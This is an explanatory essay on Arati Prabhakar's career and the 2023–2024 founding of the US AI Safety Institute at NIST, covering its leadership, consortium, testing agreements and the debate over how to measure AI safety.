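# Arati Prabhakar and the Founding of the US AI Safety Institute at NIST

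## NIST and Prabhakar's career before the AI Safety Institute

Arati Prabhakar, an American engineer and applied physicist, was President Joe Biden's science adviser from October 2022 to January 2025. During those years the US government set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI models and write guidance on their safety. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. Prabhakar had run NIST from 1993 to 1997 but was no longer in charge of it. As science adviser, she headed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

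### What NIST does

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its main work is measurement science, the study of how to measure something reliably enough that different people testing the same thing get comparable results. Its laboratories in Maryland and Colorado develop test methods, publish checked data and supply reference materials, which are samples with properties NIST has measured, so other laboratories can use them to check their instruments. NIST staff also help industry groups write technical standards. NIST is not a regulator, so it can't fine a company or ban a product. Its standards are voluntary unless a law, another agency or a contract makes them binding.

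If everyone measures in the same way, a carmaker can write down the specifications of a part and quickly find several suppliers able to meet them, as NIST's director said in a May 2024 speech, *SCSP AI Expo for National Competitiveness*. Power grids, banks and satellite navigation systems all depend on time signals that engineers calibrate against NIST's atomic clock, as Kruger and Schacht (1998) explained to members of Congress in *The National Institute of Standards and Technology*.

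NIST has also measured software for decades. Its staff began testing automated fingerprint identification in the 1960s and went on to iris, speaker and face recognition, according to *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, the 2023 congressional testimony of Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's program on trustworthy AI. In the face recognition tests, developers submit their software and NIST staff run it on photographs the developers haven't seen. NIST then publishes how often each program fails to match two pictures of the same person and how often it wrongly matches pictures of different people. Developers can use the results to compare their products with competitors', and a government agency that wants a system for border checks can compare the candidates without relying on sellers' claims.

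Since the 1990s NIST has run the Text Retrieval Conference, in which research teams test their search methods on shared collections of text so that their scores are comparable. A 2010 NIST study, which Tabassi cited, estimated that without the conference Americans would have spent an extra 3.5 billion hours using search engines between 1999 and 2009. I would not rely on that number, because NIST was estimating its own usefulness and nobody can observe what would have happened without the conference. It is plausible that the conference helped, though, because teams find out sooner which ideas work when they can compare their results.

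AI systems that do many different things are harder to test than a fingerprint matcher. Tabassi told Congress that accuracy alone isn't enough to judge whether a system is fit to use, because that depends on what people use it for and how much harm a mistake would do. An error rate that is fine for sorting holiday photographs may be unacceptable for identifying a suspect. She also said NIST's work at the time was only a small part of the research needed to test trustworthy AI.

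### The AI Risk Management Framework

Before the institute existed, NIST's best-known work on AI was the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. It guides organizations that build or use AI in identifying and reducing the risks. Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, well before Prabhakar joined the White House. NIST staff, not Prabhakar, developed it through workshops, public drafts and a formal request for comments.

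The framework has four functions, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a bank wants to screen loan applications with an AI system. To govern the system, the bank decides who is responsible for it and what rules they follow. To map the risks, staff work out where the bank will use the system, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. They measure those risks, for example by testing whether the system wrongly rejects applicants from one group more often than from another. To manage the risks, they act on the results, which may mean fixing the system, limiting its use or dropping it.

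NIST's framework also defined a trustworthy system as one that is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias kept under control. Some of these qualities are much easier to measure than others. Security researchers can attack a system and count how often they succeed, and NIST had built a public testbed called Dioptra for such experiments. Fairness is harder to measure because people disagree about what is fair, and Tabassi acknowledged that the standard may vary with culture and context.

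The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not check whether those who say they use it really do. Tabassi reported that companies and public bodies in the US and abroad were adopting it and that it had been "exceptionally well-received". This is NIST's description of its own work, and adoption is weak evidence of the framework's effect because a company can adopt it without changing much. Still, the framework gave NIST a network of people to work with. When the agency started a public group in June 2023 to extend the guidance to generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), about 1,000 people took part. The group discussed how to disclose incidents and how to test models before release, which the AI Safety Institute would soon be working on too.

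### Running NIST, 1993 to 1997

Prabhakar earned a doctorate in applied physics at the California Institute of Technology, where she learned that she did not want a life in research. *Biden Picks Former NIST and DARPA Head Arati Prabhakar as Science Adviser* (Thomas, 2022) quotes a 2020 interview in which she said that science's verbs are "know" and "understand"; she preferred engineering's "solve" and "create". She spent seven years at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, working mostly on semiconductors. President Bill Clinton then chose her to direct NIST. She took office on May 28, 1993, at age 34. She was the first woman in the post and led a staff of about 3,000.

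By then NIST was helping American companies compete as well as doing its measurement work. Congress had given it that mandate, along with its present name, in 1988, and two programs grew out of it. The Advanced Technology Program shared the cost of risky early research with companies, which had to put up at least half the money. The other, which became the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, helped fund centers that advised small manufacturers on equipment and methods. The centers' founders had meant to spread the newest technology, but Kruger and Schacht noted that most client firms needed technology that was already proven.

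Clinton planned to quadruple NIST's budget, from $384 million in fiscal year 1993 to roughly $1.5 billion in 1997. Prabhakar's job was to explain to Congress what the money was for. At a July 1993 hearing at NIST, described in the American Institute of Physics's *NIST Field Hearing* (1993), she presented the manufacturing centers as near-term help and the technology grants as a longer investment. Members of the House subcommittee asked whether the laboratories would lose out. She answered that it was "essential" to strengthen them at the same time, and said that Clinton wanted to double their research budget, which had barely grown since the early 1970s, in four years.

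The following March she returned to request $935 million, an increase of $414.8 million in a year when overall discretionary spending was frozen. The senior Republican on the subcommittee, Tom Lewis, called the increase "gargantuan" and asked how she would prevent waste. She pointed to outside advisers, program evaluations and modest growth in staff. The mood was still friendly, and AIP's *Good Day on Capitol Hill for NIST* (1994) found no sign of serious trouble ahead, but the Republicans won control of Congress eight months later.

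The figures that Kruger and Schacht give for the two industry programs show how fast they had grown, and what happened next:

| Fiscal year | Advanced Technology Program ($ million) | Manufacturing centers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 67.9 | 16.9 |
| 1994 | 199.5 | 30.3 |
| 1995 | 431.0, of which Congress took back 90.0 | 90.6, of which Congress took back 16.3 |
| 1996 | 221.0 | 80.0 |
| 1997 | 225.0, of which Congress took back 7.0 | 95.0 |

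The cuts began within weeks of the new Congress taking office. By late February 1995, the House had voted to take back $107 million of that year's technology grants, and a subcommittee had proposed taking back another $46.6 million from the rest of NIST, including $19.5 million from the laboratories. NIST protested that it could open only about 10 new manufacturing centers that year instead of 36.

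The dispute was about principle as well as money. A witness from a libertarian think tank, whose testimony is in the Cato Institute's *Advanced Technology Program*, called the grants corporate welfare, "wasted in a market that already produces world-class technology". AIP's *Two House Panels Contemplate the Fate of NIST Technology Programs* (1995) reports Prabhakar's reply to this charge at two House hearings in March 1995. She argued that the government did not pick winners, since companies proposed the projects, private-sector experts helped to judge them, and many of the recipients were small firms. I don't think this fully answers the objection, because the grants were subsidies even if the recipients chose the projects. Entrepreneurs at one of the hearings argued more convincingly that their technologies were too immature for venture capitalists and too general for any single company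 to capture the profits, so private investors would spend too little on them. That is a good reason for some public funding, but in 1995 it was too early to tell whether this program was spending the money well. Prabhakar said only that the early evidence was encouraging.

House Republicans wanted to end the technology grants. The program survived because the administration insisted on it, but it received only enough money to cover grants NIST had already made. In April 1996 Prabhakar told the appropriations subcommittee that she hoped to "squeeze out" some money for new ones. The subcommittee's chairman, Harold Rogers, sharply reminded her that Congress had not intended this, according to AIP's *NIST Receives Congressional Support for In-House Laboratories* (1996).

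The laboratories had much broader support. A 1995 bill to abolish the Commerce Department would have privatized them, but at a hearing a year later even Gil Gutknecht, a Republican who still wanted to abolish the department, called their work "an important government function". The physicist Kumar Patel argued at the same hearing that a private owner would keep its results to itself, when a standard is meant for everybody to use. By 1996 Congress largely agreed that the government should do measurement work, but there was very little agreement that it should pay companies to develop inventions.

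Despite support for the laboratories, their funding rose by only 3.7% in 1996 and 3.5% in 1997, far too slowly to double in four years. NIST's total budget fell by 18% between 1995 and 1997, to $565 million. This was still almost 50% more than in 1993, but little more than a third of what Clinton had planned.

The buildings suffered as well. NIST had warned that its facilities were becoming so obsolete that some advanced research might be impossible in them, and in 1993 the administration and Congress backed a ten-year, $540 million plan to modernize them. Congress provided about $220 million by 1995, then took back $61 million that NIST had not yet committed. (In 2023, the National Academies' *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology’s Mission* (2023) reported, 63% of the research facilities at the two main sites still fell short of the department's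 standards.)

Prabhakar resigned in March 1997 to work in industry. Congress finally ended funding for the technology grants in fiscal year 2008. According to the summary of her oral history at AIP, she concentrated on building up the two industry programs. She did not bring a specialty in measurement to her later work on AI, but she had learned at NIST how to run a measurement agency and how quickly Congress can cut its funding.

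### From agency head to White House adviser

Prabhakar then spent more than a decade in Silicon Valley, mostly as a venture capitalist. From 2012 to 2017 she directed DARPA, which had a budget of almost $3 billion. She became head of OSTP in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, and she said AI "hijacked" most of her first year.

Prabhakar's new job at OSTP gave her access to the president but very little direct power. In The Verge's *Biden’s top tech adviser says AI is a ‘today problem’* (2024), she said she could not spend money on research or order people to stop things. At NIST and DARPA, she had run agencies with their own budgets and responsibilities. She described the OSTP post as "a staff job to the president first and foremost", with a "very tiny budget" and about 140 people, nearly all on loan from other agencies, universities or nonprofits. Their task was to look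 across the government for gaps and get somebody to deal with them.

OSTP usually had to rely on others to act. An agency could act under existing laws and with money it already had, the president could sign an executive order, or the White House could ask Congress for a new law. OSTP could push for any of these, but it could not itself pass a law, sign an order or direct NIST's laboratories. Its one formal role in AI was to house the National AI Initiative Office, which Congress had created, as Prabhakar (2023) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar*.

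In the fall of 2023, the editor Lisa Margonelli asked Prabhakar how OSTP could lead on AI without statutory power (Margonelli 2023, *How does this country do big things?*). Prabhakar answered mostly with an example. OSTP had initiated a meeting on May 4, 2023, between Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Voluntary commitments followed, including a promise of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. By the time of the interview, 15 companies had signed up. Prabhakar conceded that the commitments would not solve everything, and described her office's role as drawing the White House's attention to AI and explaining what the technology could and could not do.

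This is her own account, and it's unclear from it how much of the result was due to OSTP rather than to Harris, other White House staff or the companies themselves. Her account shows that OSTP could bring people together and advise them, but testing AI models takes laboratories, permanent technical staff and a budget, and the White House had to turn to an agency for those. Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave much of that work to NIST. NIST's director at the time attributed the choice to the agency's long experience of building trust in new technologies, and in AI in particular.

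## How the institute and its consortium were set up, 2023 to 2024

### The Oval Office demonstration and the executive order

In March 2023 Prabhakar took a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden what ChatGPT could do. She described this to Steven Levy in a WIRED interview that Ben's Bites reproduced. Biden had just given Bruce Springsteen a medal and had mentioned a lawsuit between their home states, New Jersey and Delaware. Prabhakar and her colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain the case to a first grader, then to write a Supreme Court brief about it and a song in Springsteen's style. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog behind the presidential desk. By her account, Biden could hardly believe it, and she explained that these models are computer systems that make statistical predictions from data.

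Levy asked which AI issues engaged Biden most after that. Prabhakar answered that the main change was in "his sense of urgency". The demonstration may well have helped, but its effect is hard to isolate because Biden, as she acknowledged, already knew something about AI, ChatGPT was constantly in the news, and other people in the White House were worried too.

Biden and his chief of staff put Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, in charge of AI strategy, and Reed led the creation of the executive order, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile based partly on interviews with him. Reed chaired a meeting of senior officials on AI, scheduled three times a week. Prabhakar and the president's economic and national security advisers attended regularly, and Gina Raimondo, the secretary of commerce, also took part.

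Prabhakar had traced the companies' voluntary commitments to a meeting her office initiated, but the profile reports that Reed's office drafted them with the companies. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) credits Harris, who convened the chief executives. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) adds that Raimondo helped secure the commitments. All four probably contributed, but these accounts come largely from the people they credit or from their offices, so they don't show who contributed most.

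Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. It created a White House AI Council to coordinate the work, chaired by whoever held Reed's post. The order listed 28 officials as members, including the director of OSTP.

### What the order required of NIST

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the secretary of commerce, "acting through" NIST's director, to carry out NIST's tasks. Most of the tasks were due within 270 days.

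| Task for NIST | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Start work with industry on how suppliers of synthetic DNA should screen orders for dangerous sequences | 180 days (April 27, 2024) |
| Develop a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI | 270 days (July 26, 2024) |
| Extend its guidance on secure software development to generative AI and dual-use foundation models | 270 days |
| Launch an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially harmful ones | 270 days |
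| Establish guidelines for developers' red-teaming, and help to make testing environments available | 270 days |
| Write guidelines for agencies on judging differential privacy, a mathematical method of protecting individuals' data | 365 days (October 29, 2024) |
| Develop tools to help agencies manage the risks of their own AI | 90 days after the White House budget office issued its guidance |

The order also gave the Commerce Department two related jobs without assigning them to NIST: a report on ways to identify AI-generated content, due in 240 days, and a plan for international work on AI standards, due in 270.

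The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose AI model that can perform seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Developers of such models had to report their red-teaming results to the government. Once NIST had written its red-teaming guidance, these results were to come from tests based on it, so the guidance would have more force than NIST's usual voluntary advice. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

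The order did not require companies to hand their models to NIST for testing. In January 2024, the Associated Press asked Tabassi whether NIST would decide which models to red-team. She said it would not, and that its job was to develop the measurement science and standards, which would include "some evaluations". She also confirmed that she had called the July deadline "almost impossible". Her team then had a little more than a dozen people, though they could build on guidance NIST had started in June 2023.

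Prabhakar's office had a formal part in only two of the tasks in the table, DNA screening and the tools for agencies. For evaluation and red-teaming, which became the core of the institute's work, the order required Commerce to coordinate with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and with the National Science Foundation on testing environments. It did not name OSTP, though Commerce could bring in other agencies.

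### The announcement and the institute's legal footing

Two days after Biden signed the order, Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London. She was in Britain for the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and companies hosted by the British prime minister at Bletchley Park. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said that she and Biden "have established" an AI safety institute to create rigorous standards for testing models.

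The White House said the same day that the institute would be part of NIST, write guidelines and benchmarks, and test models for dangerous capabilities. Regulators could use its technical guidance when writing rules on subjects such as labeling AI content or preventing algorithmic discrimination. The institute would also exchange information with Britain's planned AI safety institute.

Raimondo attended the summit, and Commerce's announcement quotes her and Laurie Locascio, NIST's director. Neither announcement mentions Prabhakar. The institute was still mostly a plan. Harris spoke of it as already established, but Commerce wrote that it "will establish" the institute, which had no director until February.

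In June 2024, Prabhakar said in Hendrix's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2024) that Biden's order "instructed NIST to start an AI safety institute". But the order's text does not mention an AI safety institute. Its closest passages are a general call for "institutions" to test AI systems before use and an instruction to launch an initiative on evaluation.

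Commerce described the connection more carefully in its announcements, which present the institute as established "at the direction of President Biden" to support the duties that the order gave the department. In a release carried in Fierce Network's *NIST seeks collaborators for consortium supporting AI safety* (2023), NIST likewise called the institute and its consortium "part of NIST's response" to the order. So Biden apparently told Commerce to create the institute, but not in the order itself. Prabhakar, who was speaking off the cuff, conflated that instruction with the order. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) made a similar mistake, tracing to the order some of the institute's tasks that appear only in the announcement.

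NIST already had the power to study AI, publish guidance and sign research agreements, so the institute's legal basis did not depend on the executive order, which a new president could revoke in a day. The consortium's founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), cites several statutes as its authority, including the law on cooperative research agreements and a section on NIST's AI work that Congress added in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

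President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The revocation did not close the institute, but no statute required the government to keep it. Congress provided its first $10 million in 2024 without passing a law to establish it, so a later commerce secretary could rename it or change its purpose without a vote in Congress. Commerce had also publicly tied the institute to Biden's order. This exposed it to a second Trump order, published in the Federal Register (2025), which required officials to review every action taken under Biden's order.

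### Who ran the institute

On February 7, 2024, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's director and Tabassi as its chief technology officer, MeriTalk reported. Kelly was a lawyer who had worked on financial regulation and technology at the National Economic Council, the White House office for economic policy. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* calls her a driving force behind the domestic parts of the executive order. Kelly would manage the institute and coordinate with the rest of the government, and Tabassi, who had long experience of testing at NIST, would lead the technical programs.

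Prabhakar endorsed the appointment in the same announcement. She called Kelly "a great choice" and said she was confident that Kelly would build on "NIST's strong track record" to carry out the order. The announcement identified Prabhakar as OSTP director and "former NIST Director". The second title was useful because Kelly came from the White House, not NIST's laboratories, and it showed that someone who had run the agency supported her. The endorsement does not show that Prabhakar had any say in the choice. Reed and Lael Brainard, who headed the National Economic Council, supplied similar statements, and of the three, only Brainard had worked with Kelly there.

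NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* dates the next appointments to April 16. The most prominent appointee was Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. In his new job he would design and run tests of frontier models, the most capable in existence, for abilities that might threaten national security, and advise on reducing the risks.

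Four others joined him. Adam Russell, from the University of Southern California, became chief vision officer, and Mara Quintero Campbell moved from another part of Commerce to run operations. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, took charge of relations with civil society groups. Mark Latonero came from Prabhakar's office, where he had been deputy director of the National AI Initiative Office, to lead international work. Earlier he had worked on the AI Risk Management Framework at NIST. The Commerce Department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, includes statements from Raimondo, Reed and Locascio, but none from Prabhakar.

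Authority over the institute therefore ran from Raimondo through Locascio to Kelly. Raimondo released the institute's strategy in May 2024, as an international AI summit was beginning in Seoul, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. Reed's role was to coordinate AI policy from the White House.

Prabhakar had briefed the president, attended Reed's meetings and helped produce the order. She publicly supported the institute once it existed. There is no evidence that she proposed it, picked NIST to house it or selected its staff. She may have given advice in private, since she knew NIST better than anyone else in the White House, but that is a guess.

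### Guidance and testing agreements

In July 2024, Kelly described the institute's work in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. The institute would test new models before release, publish guidance on testing and reducing risks, and do research to improve both. She thought it unusual for one government body to do all three, but said AI was changing too quickly for an agency to issue guidance and leave it unchanged.

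The interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked why the government was needed if companies already had an incentive to make their products safe. Kelly replied that the stakes were very high and that laboratories and nonprofits were producing different standards, so somebody had to set a common one. She also said that the government had its own expertise, since defense and intelligence agencies know about cyberattacks and other departments know about biological threats. This last point is the most persuasive, because a company can hire excellent engineers and still not know what the intelligence agencies know about hostile states.

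On the 270-day deadline, July 26, Commerce and NIST released the final guides on generative AI and secure software, along with the plan for international standards. The institute also released its own draft guidance on preventing deliberate misuse of powerful models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, and gave the public 45 days to comment. Kelly said the government had not missed a single deadline in the order. Allen stressed that the misuse guidance was voluntary for developers.

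Testing also depended on the companies' consent. Kelly said in July that all the leading developers of frontier models had committed to working with the institute on tests. The first formal agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, came on August 29, 2024. Each company agreed to give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, and to do joint research with it on evaluating the models and making them safer. The institute planned to give the companies feedback in collaboration with its British counterpart.

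Early access was valuable because a dangerous flaw is much easier to fix before millions of people are using a model. But the institute couldn't compel other companies to sign, and it had no power to stop a release if a test went badly. The institute negotiated the agreements, and nothing suggests that Prabhakar helped.

### The consortium

NIST could not develop methods for testing advanced AI on its own, so in a notice of November 2, 2023, it asked companies, universities, nonprofits and other government agencies what they could contribute. It aimed to build "a new measurement science" for AI, with reliable methods that different organizations can share. NIST (2023) planned a workshop for November 17 and asked for letters of interest by December 2.

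NIST promised to choose among complete applications on a first come, first served basis. Each successful applicant then had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract that lets a federal laboratory share staff, equipment and results with outside partners, but not pay them. Members offered expertise in subjects from red-teaming to psychometrics, or supplied data, models and meeting space. Organizations that could not legally sign one of these contracts could join under a separate agreement.

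Raimondo launched the consortium with more than 200 members in February 2024, the day after she appointed Kelly. By that fall, the U.S. Department of Commerce counted about 280, including hospitals, banks, universities, civil society groups and the leading AI developers. The members initially worked in five groups, which covered generative AI risk management, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. In July, Kelly said the institute had just added task forces on narrower questions such as biosecurity and safeguards.

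It is hard to say what the consortium itself produced. Its members were there to help improve NIST's tests and guidance, and NIST published the results under its own name. The July 2024 guides covered many of the same topics as the working groups, but they also drew on the public group NIST had started before the consortium.

Having so many companies involved caused concern, because some would be helping to write the tests for their own products. When the Associated Press raised this with Tabassi, she pointed out that NIST had published the agreement members had to sign. She had given a stronger answer a moment earlier, when asked about members of the House science committee who had complained of learning that NIST planned to award grants through the institute, which suggested a lack of openness. Tabassi replied that NIST consulted widely, but "we are the ultimate authors of whatever we produce",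 and that it never delegated this.

That is a safeguard because no company can veto a guideline, but companies can influence a text without writing it. NIST's small team needed the members' expertise, and the leading developers knew far more about their own models than outsiders did. Allen suggested to Kelly that the institute's guidance amounted to best practices that the consortium had identified, with industry taking part, and she agreed that this was fair. The other members and the public comment periods could partly balance the companies' influence if universities and civil society groups had enough staff to keep up.

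The consortium outlasted the order it was meant to serve, but NIST dropped "safety" from its name. On May 29, 2026, NIST announced that the AI Safety Institute Consortium was now the NIST AI Consortium. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* noted that the institute had dropped the same word almost a year earlier. NIST now cited the 2020 act and the Trump administration's AI policies as the basis for the work. The 2023 notice's goal of promoting "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" became "the development and use of AI" in the 2026 announcement. The new goals included encouraging the adoption of American AI.

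The consortium's work changed less than its name. Of the six new task groups, one would study evaluation methods, another would draft testing standards, and a third would help assess AI's risks and impacts. NIST was restarting the old group on chemical and biological security. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, NIST said it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" that August, so the consortium had evidently been fairly inactive.

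The members' new agreements also restrict what they can say in public. They may describe the consortium only by using a statement NIST has written or reposting NIST's announcements, and they must send any opinion article to NIST for clearance. NIST has good reason to stop companies from advertising their membership as a government endorsement. But the 2023 notice had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", and a member who thought companies had too much influence would now need NIST's permission to say so publicly.

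## Prabhakar's view of how to measure whether AI is safe

In June 2024, Prabhakar told Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, that NIST had to produce benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to score different models), standards and methods for judging how safe, effective and trustworthy advanced AI is. She called this "an extremely challenging question". Her views on how to answer it come from interviews, so they describe a general approach rather than a detailed method.

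### The comparison with clinical trials

In August 2023 an Associated Press reporter asked Prabhakar how realistic it was to make AI models explainable, which Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer had called a priority. She answered that these systems are opaque by nature, but so are most of the risks people live with (Fortune, *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks…*, 2023). As an example, she said she takes a medicine every day and can't predict exactly how it will act on her cells. Before clinical trials, she said, anybody could sell a powder or syrup that might cure you or kill you. Trials gave doctors a way to know enough about a drug to use it. She thought AI needed something similar, though she did not expect "perfect measures".

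Researchers can test a drug without understanding how it works. They give it to some patients, give others a placebo or the usual treatment, and compare the results. Testers can likewise count a model's harmful answers without knowing what produced them. But if you don't understand the mechanism, it is hard to predict what will happen in conditions you haven't tested. This is a bigger problem for a chatbot than for a pill, because people can ask a chatbot anything.

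In the interview with Hendrix, Prabhakar proposed testing AI for particular uses. A drug trial shows whether a drug is safe and effective enough for people with a certain disease. For AI, she said, the question is whether a model is safe, effective and trustworthy enough for how somebody will use it in a particular system. She called giving medical advice and thinking up new forms of poetry "completely different applications". Tabassi had made much the same point about accuracy to Congress in 2023.

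A test can show roughly how often a model gives harmful advice, but not how much harmful advice is acceptable. That depends on the benefits and on the alternatives, such as whether the patient could see a doctor instead. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this judgment for drugs and can refuse approval, but NIST has no such power over AI. The comparison with drugs therefore describes the evidence people need well, but leaves open who should act on it.

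It also fits AI badly in one respect, because a test result can soon go out of date. A drug remains the same chemical after its trial, but developers often update their models, and a business can give a model new instructions or connect it to new tools.

### Three dimensions of risk

In her July 2024 interview with The Verge, Prabhakar complained that people had an oversimplified idea of where AI's capabilities, and so its risks, come from. Most of the discussion was about scale, the idea that models become more capable when developers train them on more data with more computing power. She added two other dimensions.

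A model trained on biological data, sensor readings or government records about people can have different capabilities and risks from one trained on ordinary text. The risks also depend on the system around the model. Prabhakar pointed out that nobody interacts with a bare model, since even a chatbot is a model inside a larger piece of software. The same output may display a sentence on a screen in one system and move a car or a missile in another.

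The computing thresholds in Biden's reporting rule mainly reflected the first dimension, though the lower threshold for biological models also partly reflected the second. Such thresholds can't capture the third, because what people later build around a model doesn't change how much computing was used to train it.

Prabhakar also doubted that existing benchmarks showed much about what happens when people use these models. She said that if you think AI models are complex and opaque, "you should try human beings". A model may give correct advice that a frightened patient misreads, and testing the model alone will not detect this.

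Prabhakar told The Verge that the institute was taking the right first steps by working with companies to establish the current best practices for red-teaming. But she said those practices were "not very good compared to the scale of the challenge", and that improving them would take deep research in companies and universities. This was a frank admission, because the administration had relied on red-teaming in both the companies' voluntary commitments and the executive order.

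### An invented example

Suppose testers ask a model 100 medical questions and judge two of its answers harmful. The obvious estimate is that the model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, but with only 100 questions, chance could make that estimate much too high or too low.

A 95% interval shows how much. Call the true rate *p*. If each answer independently has that chance of being harmful, the probability of getting two or fewer harmful answers is:

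(1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup> + 100*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>99</sup> + 4,950*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>98</sup>

The three terms are the chances of exactly zero, one and two harmful answers. The upper end of the interval, about 7%, is the value of *p* at which their sum falls to 2.5%. The lower end, about 0.2%, is the value at which the chance of two or more harmful answers is 2.5%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere in this range. If patients ask the model 10,000 questions a day, it could give anywhere from roughly 24 to 700 harmful answers a day.

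The interval is also too wide for comparing similar models. If a second model gives five harmful answers to the same number of questions, its interval runs from about 1.6% to 11%, so the test can't show which model is safer. A longer test would narrow the interval, to about 1.2% to 3.1% for 20 harmful answers in 1,000.

But a longer test of the same kind would not show how the model performs in other uses. If the questions came from a medical exam, the interval applies only to exam questions. Real patients leave out symptoms, misspell drug names and ask follow-up questions, so the model's rate with them could be well outside the interval. The test would be of almost no use for judging the model's legal advice.

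The harm a model causes also depends on the system around it. If the true rate of harmful answers is 2%, and a clinic has a nurse who reads every answer and stops nine out of ten harmful ones, patients see harmful answers only 0.2% of the time. Another company might let the same model, with the same test score, order prescriptions with nobody checking, so that a mistake leads directly to a patient taking the wrong drug.

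After the institute had become CAISI, staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman described these problems in general terms in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. They warned that evaluators sometimes apply results beyond the setting they tested, and that some leave out error bars. They also noted that many evaluations lack a baseline, such as expert physicians' performance on the same task. Without one, it is hard to know whether 2% is alarming or an improvement.

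### The institute's testing plan

Elizabeth Kelly presented the institute's plan on June 11, 2024, the day before Prabhakar's interview with Tech Policy Press. Her slides, included in Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), set out the testing, guidance and research she later described at CSIS. The institute planned to test frontier models first for capabilities that could threaten national security.

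The institute began with the most capable models and asked what dangerous things they could do, whereas Prabhakar, in her comparison, began with a use and asked whether a model was safe enough for it.

The institute's approach makes more sense for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon won't keep to the uses a developer had in mind, so testing only those uses would miss the danger. Testers also can't know before release what systems people will build around a model, so it is reasonable to look for the worst the model can do. Prabhakar's third dimension still applies. A model with a web browser and the ability to run code may be far more dangerous than the same model answering questions in a chat window, so testers have to give it realistic tools.

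The plan was much weaker on everyday harm. Prabhakar told The Verge that the first real acceleration in harm from generative AI seemed to be fake nude images, mostly of women and girls. She stressed that this did not require the technology to advance much. Testing whether the newest models could help with weapons would not have caught this harm, and a model that passed those tests would not necessarily be fit to advise patients.

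She also preferred, where possible, to deal with harmful uses instead of controlling the technology itself. Many of these uses, such as fraud, were already illegal, although AI made the law harder to enforce at scale. Models are difficult to control because they are software, and the same skill often has good and bad uses. A model that finds security flaws can help an attacker exploit them or a company repair them. A capability test can show that the model has the skill, but can't predict which use will be more common.

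The two approaches are compatible if the institute's tests are only one part of the evidence. With a small staff and voluntary testing agreements, the institute could not have checked every use of every model, and it was sensible to start with dangers that could be catastrophic. The research part of the plan also went further than Prabhakar's comparison with drugs by including work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Better explanations could help testers predict how a model will behave in situations they haven't tried.

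### Kratsios's objection

Michael Kratsios, who succeeded Prabhakar as director of OSTP under Trump, thought NIST had become too involved in safety testing. According to FedScoop's *Kratsios: NIST needs ‘to go back to basics’ on standards for AI*, he told a technology industry group in July 2025 that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into "a safety model evaluation agency". He objected especially to tests for existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. He thought NIST should return to standards and measurement science, and industry could then run whatever evaluations it wanted.

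This argument has some merit. A good standard can apply to far more models than a small government team could test, and hospitals and banks know more about their own uses of AI than NIST does. Kratsios also complained in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025) that no one could really define safety. Prabhakar's phrase "safe enough" doesn't solve that problem, since people still have to decide how safe is enough.

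But Kratsios's contrast between evaluating safety and doing measurement science is hard to maintain. Prabhakar had described evaluation as an unsolved measurement problem, and Kratsios said much the same at CSIS. Often, he said, a biologist sits in front of a model and tries to get it to reveal something dangerous. It was unclear whether anyone could scale this up or standardize it, and he called how to measure models "still an open scientific question". To answer that question, researchers have to evaluate models and see which methods work. NIST had worked this way for decades in face recognition, where its staff designed the tests and ran them.

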